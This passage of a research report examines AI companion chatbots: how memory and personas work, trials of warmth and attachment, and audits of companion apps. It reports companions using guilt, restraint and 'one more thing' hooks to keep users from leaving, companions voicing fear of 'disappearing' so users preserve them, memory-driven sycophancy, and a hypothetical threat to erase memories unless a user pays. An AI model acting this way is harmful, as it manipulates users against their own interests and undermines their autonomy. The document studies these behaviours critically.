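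The term "coercive control" is much easier to justify when an abuser sets up the chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues describe an American man convicted of stalking after he created chatbots that impersonated a former friend. He gave one details about her job, her husband and her mother's death, and programmed another to invite strangers to her home, some of whom came. He used the chatbots to extend his harassment, choosing the target and supplying the information himself.

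An abuser could do something similar with a companion chatbot. Suppose Daniel's girlfriend had installed June on his phone, written its instructions and arranged to read his conversations. She could have June ask where he was and criticise his friends, then punish him at home for what he said. She would have a personal connection to him and power over his life outside the app. If this had a serious effect on him, and she knew or ought to have known that it would, section 76 could apply to her even though June had written the messages.

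## How could memory and a stable persona make a sequence harder to leave?

A chatbot that remembers its users could cite their old promises, return to requests they put off and choose new requests to suit them. If it also has a stable persona, refusing it can feel like letting someone down. Researchers have found that memory often makes language models more agreeable, and that people grieve when a companion changes or disappears. Neither finding shows that memory or a stable persona makes people accept larger requests. Companions also forget a lot and drift out of character, which limits how well they could use memory over a long sequence of requests.

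### How a chatbot remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so *AnchorMem* (2026) calls it "stateless". Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles a text called a prompt, and the model replies to it. If June appears to remember something about Daniel, that information was in the prompt.

The simplest kind of memory is the conversation itself, which the software copies into each new prompt. Once the conversation fills the context window, the most text a model can process at once, the software has to leave something out, usually the oldest messages. *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026) gives reported window sizes of about 3,000 tokens for the free version of Character.AI and 128,000 for ChatGPT's top plan. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word,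 so 3,000 tokens hold roughly 2,250 words. Larger windows cost more to run, and models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

Operators have three main ways around this limit, and they often combine them:

- **A running summary.** A model condenses the older part of the conversation into a short text, which stays in the prompt.
- **A stored profile.** The software keeps a list of facts about the user, such as a job or a partner's name, and adds it to every prompt.
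- **Retrieval.** The software saves past passages or short notes and searches them when a new message arrives. It usually converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then picks the closest matches.

Some systems also revise what they store. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes MemoryBank, a system built with companionship in mind. It infers what the user is like from past conversations and keeps or drops memories according to their age and importance.

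Users have limited control over what a chatbot stores. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented users. On average, the memories visible to users contained about 20% less than the systems had stored, and all five systems still revealed some information after the researchers had deleted it. June could therefore bring up something that Daniel cannot find on the app's memory page.

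### How a chatbot keeps a character

Developers usually keep a persona stable by putting instructions that describe the character at the start of every prompt. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes a longer version, a character file for an AI research collaborator called Ada. The file contains a fixed statement of identity, eleven values, a description of Ada's voice, sample replies and notes on typical failures. The software adds it to every session alongside the stored memories, and a companion app could do the same.

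The placement of a persona's description can affect whether a model keeps to it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when an agent's persona disappears from the system-level instructions, which carry special weight, but remains visible in the conversation. Whether the agent keeps its identity then depends on what it and the user go on to say, so a model can have access to a full description of June and still not answer as June.

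Operators can also train a model on examples of how the character talks, so that it needs fewer instructions. A more direct method is to change the model's internal activity while it writes. This activity consists of large sets of numbers, in which researchers have found directions, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes research that uses these vectors to monitor and control changes in a model's character. An operator could in principle use them to make June warmer without changing the model's instructions.

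Emotional conversation seems to make a general assistant's character less stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models moved from their default persona during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to it when helping with coding or writing, but drifted when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. Someone who turns to a general assistant for comfort may therefore meet a less predictable character than someone who wants help with code.

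### One promise, three weeks later

This example shows how these parts could work together. In the first week, Daniel promises to send June a goodnight message every evening, except when he is away with his girlfriend. June replies that he should never feel he has to.

1. That evening, the whole exchange is in the context window, including the exception and June's reply.
2. After the conversation, a model extracts a note for later use: "Daniel promised to say goodnight every evening." It leaves out the exception and the reply.
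3. Three weeks pass. If Daniel and June exchange 1,500 words an evening, they have produced about 42,000 tokens, and the original conversation no longer fits in a small window.
4. Daniel mentions that he is going away for the weekend. The software searches its notes for anything related to evenings or absences and finds the promise.
5. It builds a prompt from June's character file, the note, the last few messages and Daniel's new one.
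6. The model writes a reply in June's voice, reminding Daniel that he promised a message every evening and asking whether he will still send one from the hotel.

Daniel may recognise the promise but forget the exception. He now has to keep a stricter promise than he made, even though nobody designed this request and June's tone may be friendly. A system that retrieved the original passage instead of the note would have preserved the exception.

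### Routes from continuity to commitment

Memory and persona could each help a sequence along in several ways. Most of the direct evidence comes from requests between people.

| Route | What June might do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Citing past agreements | Remind Daniel of his nightly message before asking for half an hour | Only proposed |
| Resuming an earlier request | Return on Tuesday to the secret he nearly told on Monday | Tested with further survey questions from people; only proposed for companions |
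| Choosing a likely request | Ask for money just after payday | Only proposed |
| Labelling the user | Say that he never lets anyone down | Tested between people; only proposed for companions |
| Raising the cost of leaving | Build up a history that other apps cannot use | Reported by users; effect not isolated |
| One familiar requester | Make every request in the same voice | Tested between people, with mixed results |
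| Apparent needs | Say that it gets lonely when he is away | Reported by users; not tested with growing requests |
| A relationship that seems owed something | List what it has done for him, then ask for a favour | Only proposed |

A chatbot with memory could raise agreement by choosing requests each user is likely to accept, even if earlier agreements don't make users more willing to agree. Suppose half of users accept 50% of requests for time and 10% of requests for money, and the other half do the reverse. A chatbot that picks between the two kinds at random gets 30% agreement. One that records which kind each user accepted before, and asks for that kind again, gets close to 50%.

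In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, most of them on ChatGPT. Three said their companion had expressed a fear of "disappearing". Some companions asked for "memory documents", written records of the relationship, and many encouraged their users to move them to another platform. Lee and colleagues think these apparent fears probably motivated people to act. But someone who already dreaded losing a companion might have written the records or moved the companion without being asked.

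### What users say about a shared past

The most detailed account of how users experience this continuity concerns teenagers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. They argue that a companion seems to give something back because it responds to what the user has just said, appears to share a past with them, and seems to be someone.

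Users helped maintain the shared past themselves. One kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. A third wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and punctuation back. For these users, continuity meant that the character kept its recognisable manner and remembered details about them.

Some posts describe commitments that look like the later steps of a sequence. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. Characters also acted upset when users said they would be away. These accounts make it more plausible that users find it harder to leave when a chatbot seems to need them or when leaving would mean losing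 something they value, but they do not show whether smaller requests came first.

The study also cannot show how common such experiences are. The researchers used a language model to identify authors who were probably aged 13 to 17, but could not check the results. The program that selected the quotations favored those about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping, so uneventful use was less likely to appear.

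Adults have mixed feelings about being remembered. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. One liked it when a companion asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet. Another valued a character who silently repeated a familiar gesture. They preferred the companion to carry on naturally rather than announce that it remembered. If this preference extends to requests, June might persuade Daniel more easily by asking "same time tonight?" than by reminding him of his promise, and he would be less likely to notice that it was using the promise.

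Companions annoyed people by bringing up memories at the wrong time. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if they were okay, because they had been in a low mood two days before. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things.

 

Several users also objected to the labels their companions had given them. One companion kept treating its user as guarded however openly they spoke, and another treated its user as introverted in every situation. Labels helped human requesters in the foot-in-the-door experiments, but those labels were flattering and came straight after a favour. A stale or mistaken label might only irritate people.

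Forgetting does not necessarily drive people away either. Danisan interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, who often felt hurt when a chatbot forgot something important, and many worked to restore the connection themselves. Danisan also describes research on CareCall, a voice chatbot for public health monitoring. Its users reported stronger bonds and more willingness to confide when it remembered earlier calls. The CareCall finding is the closest match to June's request for a secret, although confiding in a health service has an obvious practical purpose.

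### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

Stored memories often make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They later asked a model about the same point. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

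These are the results for GPT-5.2 with the full earlier conversation and with notes from three commercial memory systems:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The main cause seems to be the step that turns conversations into notes. It tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection, much as the note about Daniel's promise lost its exception. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was similar whether the assistant had originally supported the mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. The same influence helped when the user's stored belief was correct, with models correcting 72% to 87% of their own wrong answers on moral questions.

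Other tests mostly found similar results. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, although the average failure rate was still about 30%. *OP-Bench* (2026) more closely resembles companion use because its prompt told models to act as the user's friend. With memory on, their replies contained more deferential and approving language. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found exceptions. Memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more agreeable, possibly because it was bad at building them, and information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more agreeable.

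The most likely danger for Daniel is that June stops questioning his ideas. A stored note could keep his remark that his girlfriend would never understand but lose June's suggestion that he talk to her. But an agreeable chatbot should also be quicker to accept a refusal. These experiments measure how readily the model gives way to the user, so they don't test whether a user would go along with a sequence of growing requests from the model.

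### How much do companions actually remember?

Remembering is harder in real conversations than in most tests. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion, a total of 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages needed anything from outside the current thread. When a message did depend on the past, the relevant one was typically 2,157 messages back. A system that looked only at recent messages found these distant ones 2.2% of the time.

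Models also had trouble judging when earlier messages were relevant. They mentioned the same messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers labelled them "memories", even when nothing from the past was needed. A chatbot could therefore bring up old promises just because they appear under a "memories" heading in the prompt.

Behnam and colleagues also report results from ANCHOR, a test of whether companions keep a consistent persona across 2,008 conversations. Companions scored 44.4% for keeping to the right trajectory, and their recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three kinds of memory tested. A chatbot that cannot tell whether Daniel was anxious or cheerful last week would be poor at timing a request to suit his mood.

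Keeping a character is also difficult. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models became less faithful to their assigned personas over long dialogues, in knowledge, style and consistency. Zhao and Zhao's *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) found that having the facts about an identity is not enough to maintain it. Agents named the "parent" in their assigned identity in all 48 answers when asked about it directly, but mentioned it in only one of 48 open-ended self-descriptions.

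These failures make a subtle, well-timed sequence less likely, but a crude one needs very little memory. An operator could store the number of the last request a user accepted and have ordinary software choose the next. People may also fail to notice that a companion's memory is broken. Nine people spent a month with a Japanese-speaking companion whose memory could not accumulate, and the system never told them so. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which reports the study, warns that a commercial companion could fail the same way while remaining fluent and punctual.

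### When the companion changes

The best-documented break in continuity happened at Replika in February 2023. The company removed erotic role play for users everywhere after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Companions that had flirted back now told users to change the subject.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63), and the share that mentioned refunds rose from 0.10% (3) to 3.30% (321). In March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

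Some of this anger was surely about losing a paid feature. To test whether a change of character matters alone, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 among those who imagined no change. When the cold update came with an option to restore the old companion, the score fell to 39. Participants were reacting to a written scenario, but they were randomly assigned, so the imagined change caused the difference.

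Changes to general assistants have caused similar grief. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, restored it for paying users after a backlash, and later announced that developers would lose access in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who described the change as losing a friend. One regretted not getting to say goodbye. But some of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed preferred GPT-5 because it flattered them less.

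On 15 July 2026, the day new rules took effect in China, at least two large platforms there removed companions that users had created. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a report on people who lost AI partners that summer, describes a restaurant owner called Cheng Yu. She had just told her companion to wait for her to come home when the app replied that the companion had been deleted. A month later, she was still reading their old conversations at night.

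Companions can also disappear because a company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. 爱范儿's article on the filing, *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), reports that users would still be able to export their data if the service closed, but that the company had not promised a way to continue with their characters elsewhere. A chat log lacks the model, memory system and safety rules that would determine what the character says next.

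### Taking a companion elsewhere

Many users try to move their companions anyway. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed copied their instructions and memory records from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and other services, or to models on their own computers. One found that her companion said the same things on Grok, though perhaps less poetically. Some also repeated "anchor words", familiar phrases meant to bring back the old personality after an update.

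It is hard to tell how much such phrases restore. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a brief identity reminder with an example of the required format in long coding sessions. This improved models' compliance with formatting rules by 8.1 percentage points, but an equally structured reminder without the persona worked just as well. Any clear reminder of how the user wants a companion to write might likewise contribute to its apparent return.

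Others think a copy would not be the same companion. Cheng Yu chose to say goodbye, and one Reddit user in the teenage study thought a recreated character would not feel like the one they had known. For these people, exporting the data would make switching easier without reducing the loss.

### Why grief is not evidence of compliance

Grief after a break is good evidence of attachment, but it does not show that people accepted larger requests because they had agreed to smaller ones. Someone could mourn a companion that never asked for anything, and someone else could give a chatbot money every month and care little when it closed.

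Attachment to a character can make people less cooperative with the company that controls it. Replika users demanded refunds when their companions changed, and ChatGPT users took theirs to competitors.

Attachment could still give an operator leverage without a series of growing requests. If June told Daniel that it would lose its memories unless he upgraded by Friday, he might pay because he feared losing June, even if he had refused all its earlier requests.

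## What have trials lasting weeks found?

People who talk to a warm chatbot for several weeks become somewhat sadder to part with it, even as they find it less engaging. Giving the chatbot memory has done little to increase this attachment. None of these trials tested whether people who accepted a chatbot's small requests went on to accept larger ones.

### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the most detailed trial. Between April and June 2025, they had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

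To set the level of relationship-seeking, the researchers changed the model's internal activity instead of its written instructions. They began with about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that the software can add to the activity partway through the model. Adding it makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the strength:

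**Adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector**

The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual at λ = 0, was warmer at +0.5 and +1, and was more formal and distant at −0.5 and −1. The main analyses compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones, so the differences are probably larger than they would be between a warm model and an unadjusted one.

Steering also stopped participants from talking the model out of its assigned manner. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But along with warmth, steering changed the model's sycophancy score, which rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some effects of the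 warm versions may therefore come from their agreeing with people.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people sometimes want a thing more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished.

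In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold models on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the warm models had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold models had risen.

Over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with warm models. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and faster the warmer the model was. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to that. People also felt less understood by the model over the month.

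Both liking and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5). The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, already fairly close to the peak. An operator who wanted users to become attached would do better to make June moderately warm than as affectionate as possible.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% of participants in the four-week study chose to do it. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in the single-session study. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and on average participants did not say goodbye to warm models significantly more often than to cold ones.

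Four weeks with a warm model also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. It had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

If this pattern holds for companion apps, Daniel could enjoy his evenings with June less and still find it harder to stop. But people who are sad about an ending would not necessarily have stayed, and the trial cannot show who would have, because the researchers paid people to come back.

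### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less fit what the researchers call a dependency profile. Warm models made this profile more common, with one additional person fitting it for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The odds ratio of 1.28 implies rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones.

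The difference was larger when the researchers combined warmth with emotional topics, as a companion app usually would. About 27 in 100 people in that group fitted the profile, compared with about 18 in 100 of those who discussed policy with a cold model.

The main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so a small rise in sadness and a small fall in liking were enough to put someone in the group. The jump in sadness in the final week probably added some people too. These figures therefore do not mean that one person in 23 became addicted. About a fifth of those who used a cold model also fitted the profile, so warmth accounts for only a small part of the 23%. The result for warmth alone is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.025 on a test for an effect in one direction only.

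### What memory added

The model with memory used summaries of earlier conversations. When asked whether the model seemed to remember their earlier conversations, participants whose model had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose model did not.

Memory had no effect on most measures. It did not make the model more likeable or engaging, or change people's emotional or social health. It did shift people's view of the model about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", and it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on these two measures, at 14.5 and 11 points respectively.

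Kirk and colleagues suggest that warm models create an illusion of memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm model rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one. This can only be part of the explanation, because real memory raised the same rating by about 50 points. People could tell when a model had real memory, but mostly did not become more attached to it as a result.

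The short sessions may matter more. Even at ten minutes each, 21 sessions total only three and a half hours, whereas Daniel spends about fourteen hours talking to June in five weeks. The model had little shared history to draw on, and for half the participants that history consisted of policy debates. The participants were also a cross-section of the British public, only 8% of whom had been using AI weekly for company or emotional support. Someone who has chosen and named a companion may care much more about being remembered.

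The trial is still good evidence against a large effect of memory on ordinary people over four weeks. About 1,000 people used the model with memory and about 1,000 used it without, which was enough to detect a 3-point change in how much the model seemed like a friend.

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind had a similar result. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and neither for a third. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but memory did not increase that closeness or make it grow faster.

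Two small results suggest that memory might affect what people do. Participants whose chatbot had memory shared slightly more pieces of personal information (3.34 on average, compared with 3.04 without personalisation), and the number grew faster from day to day. They did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed they were sharing more. On the last day, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. The memory group accepted more of its plausible suggestions, by about 0.17 standard deviations, but no more of its impossible ones.

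Both signs come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the large number of outcomes, so they could easily be due to chance. If the first is real, memory could help June get more personal information from Daniel without making him feel closer to June.

### How other trials compare

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known earlier trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. People used ChatGPT by text or voice and were assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people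 about their personal problems. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with first-year university students.

| Trial | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Separation distress 6 points higher with warm models |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
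| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks, every other day | Agreeable AI left people slightly less satisfied with human contact |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | No overall effect on social health or relationships |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks, daily | Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness; a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days, 15–20 minutes a day | Closeness grew equally with and without memory |

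The eight-week persuasion experiment lasted longer than any of these, but it measured political opinions instead of attachment.

The trials had conflicting results on whether personal conversations make people more dependent on a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics made people rely on the model more than policy debates did, by 8.6 points out of 100, and the gap widened over the month. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

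The two results may conflict less than they seem to. People who choose their own topics can choose personal ones, so they are a different comparison group from people debating policy. The measures also differed. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance covered wanting to discuss problems with the model and acting on its advice, while Fang and colleagues asked about distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how long people spent chatting, which the assigned topic had affected, so their small difference is harder to interpret.

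The results also differ on whether people feel better understood over time. This feeling declined over the month in Kirk and colleagues' trial but rose slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, with both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about it after every conversation, when people had just received the chatbot's sympathy, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked once a week. Ibrahim and colleagues also erased the chatbot's memory after each conversation, so people can come to feel better understood by a chatbot that keeps no memory of their earlier conversations.

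It is also unclear whether regular use becomes a habit. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier use was associated with greater dependence, but this may be because people who were already becoming dependent used the chatbot more. Average use stayed at about 5.3 minutes a day for all four weeks, barely above the required five. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of a companion with memory, in which 19 people rated its help more highly over time but did not use it more often.

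Replika was also less habit-forming than the word games at a follow-up four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that covers Guingrich and Graziano's trial. This gives some reason to doubt that a persona and daily contact are enough to keep people coming back. However, these participants had joined a paid study, whereas most people who install Replika have presumably decided they want a companion.

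Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so this is a correlation. It does suggest that effects on lonely users could be larger even when the average effect is close to zero.

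### Do chatbots take people away from others?

The trials give little sign that a few weeks with a chatbot make people withdraw socially. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but both groups spent as much time with other people. Fang and colleagues found that people socialised slightly less by the end of four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

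*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the wellness app Flourish, found that users became slightly calmer and avoided a small decline in well-being seen in the control group. Flourish is designed to improve mental health, so these benefits may not carry over to an app that sells companionship.

Evidence from people who already use chatbots is more worrying. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. All participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

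Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described using them in a companionship-like way rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbot more intensely at the start later confided in it more. The reverse link, which would be expected if confiding in a chatbot led people to use it more intensely, did not appear. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, though an observational study cannot show which came first.

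### Requests within the trials

Most of these researchers told participants how often to talk to the chatbot and paid them to do it. Participants who returned every day were following the study's instructions, whereas Daniel would be responding to June. Researchers can learn from such a trial whether attachment grows, but not whether agreeing to one request leads people to agree to the next.

Safety measures may also have removed some of the behaviour in question. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main trial, so their results describe a chatbot that had been told not to escalate.

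Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing requests. Each week, participants discussed with the model whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether they were willing to continue with the study. Because the researchers randomised both warmth and memory, the answers to these requests for money and time could show whether either one increases agreement. They left those results for a separate paper. The donation always came out of a £5 bonus, so even those results would provide little evidence about requests that grow as June's do.

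## What do companion apps do in practice?

Several popular companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye, and Replika's chatbot has encouraged users to buy things. The main audits cover single conversations or short excerpts, so they cannot show whether an app's requests grow over weeks. Longer chat logs show that a model can become more intimate as its history with a user lengthens, but they seldom make clear whether the user or the model started the intimacy.

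### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of casual messages with the chatbot before sending a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

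| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes stopping the user, for example by grabbing an arm | 13% |
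| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, the wellness app, produced none.

The researchers' overall figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. An earlier version of the study gave 43%, which may have come from excluding both Flourish and Chai (347 of 800 replies). A summary from April 2026 still gives the share as "over one-third", consistent with 37%.

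De Freitas and colleagues used a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so the apps had no earlier sessions to draw on. Manipulation after four exchanges is evidently normal behavior for these apps. But the audit cannot show whether June would press Daniel harder in the fifth week than on the first night. These tactics also depend on the user saying goodbye, which only about a quarter of users did before leaving in the researchers' preliminary study of three apps.

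### Why people stayed

The researchers then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
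|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The often-quoted 14-fold rise comes from the last row. People sent 0.23 messages after an ordinary goodbye and 3.37 more than that in the last row, an increase of over 14 times the original number. The ratio is large because hardly anyone kept talking after an ordinary goodbye. Even the most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

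Curiosity seems to explain why that tactic worked. The companion said it had "one more thing" to say, and people stayed to find out what it was. With the other tactics, anger was linked to sending more messages but not to staying longer, which suggests people wrote a quick objection and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages. Among 250 people who replied, 75% said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

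The researchers told participants that their time was up and had them pick a farewell from a list. Someone with their own reason to leave, such as needing to sleep or catch a train, might be harder to delay. Participants also reported their feelings only after the chat ended, so the evidence about curiosity and anger is weaker than the evidence that the tactics kept people talking.

The second experiment bears more directly on growing commitment. It gave 1,160 people either five or fifteen minutes with the companion before the goodbye, and the "one more thing" reply worked equally well in both groups. Ten extra minutes is far less than five weeks with June, but the result shows that an app can get extra time from someone without first building a relationship. June could use this tactic on the first night, although it might stop working on Daniel if the "one more thing" was never interesting.

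The tactics can also drive users away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. Fear of missing out scored 43, no different from the neutral goodbye. A company that wants both longer chats and a good reputation therefore has most reason to use fear of missing out, which people object to least. But the participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and users may put up with more from a companion they like.

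### Conversations that Replika users shared

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to Reddit's Replika community between 2017 and 2023. They classified 29% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Of these, 34.3% involved harassment or violence and 25.9% involved "relational transgression", which covers disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

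Harassment or violence appeared in about 10% of all the excerpts people shared, and relational transgression in about 8%. Control and manipulation, the behaviours most relevant to a sequence of requests, were rarer, at 1.8% and 1%. Disregard, such as a chatbot changing the subject when a user mentioned that their daughter was being bullied, was twice as common as control.

Even these shares are weak evidence of what an ordinary day with Replika is like, because people tend to post screenshots that are funny, touching or shocking. In one popular challenge, users handed their Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do, which must have added to the violence in the collection. The classification may also have labelled too many posts as harmful. Two people found harmful behaviour in 23% of a random sample of 2,000 posts, compared with 29% in the whole collection, most of which GPT-4o classified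 alone.

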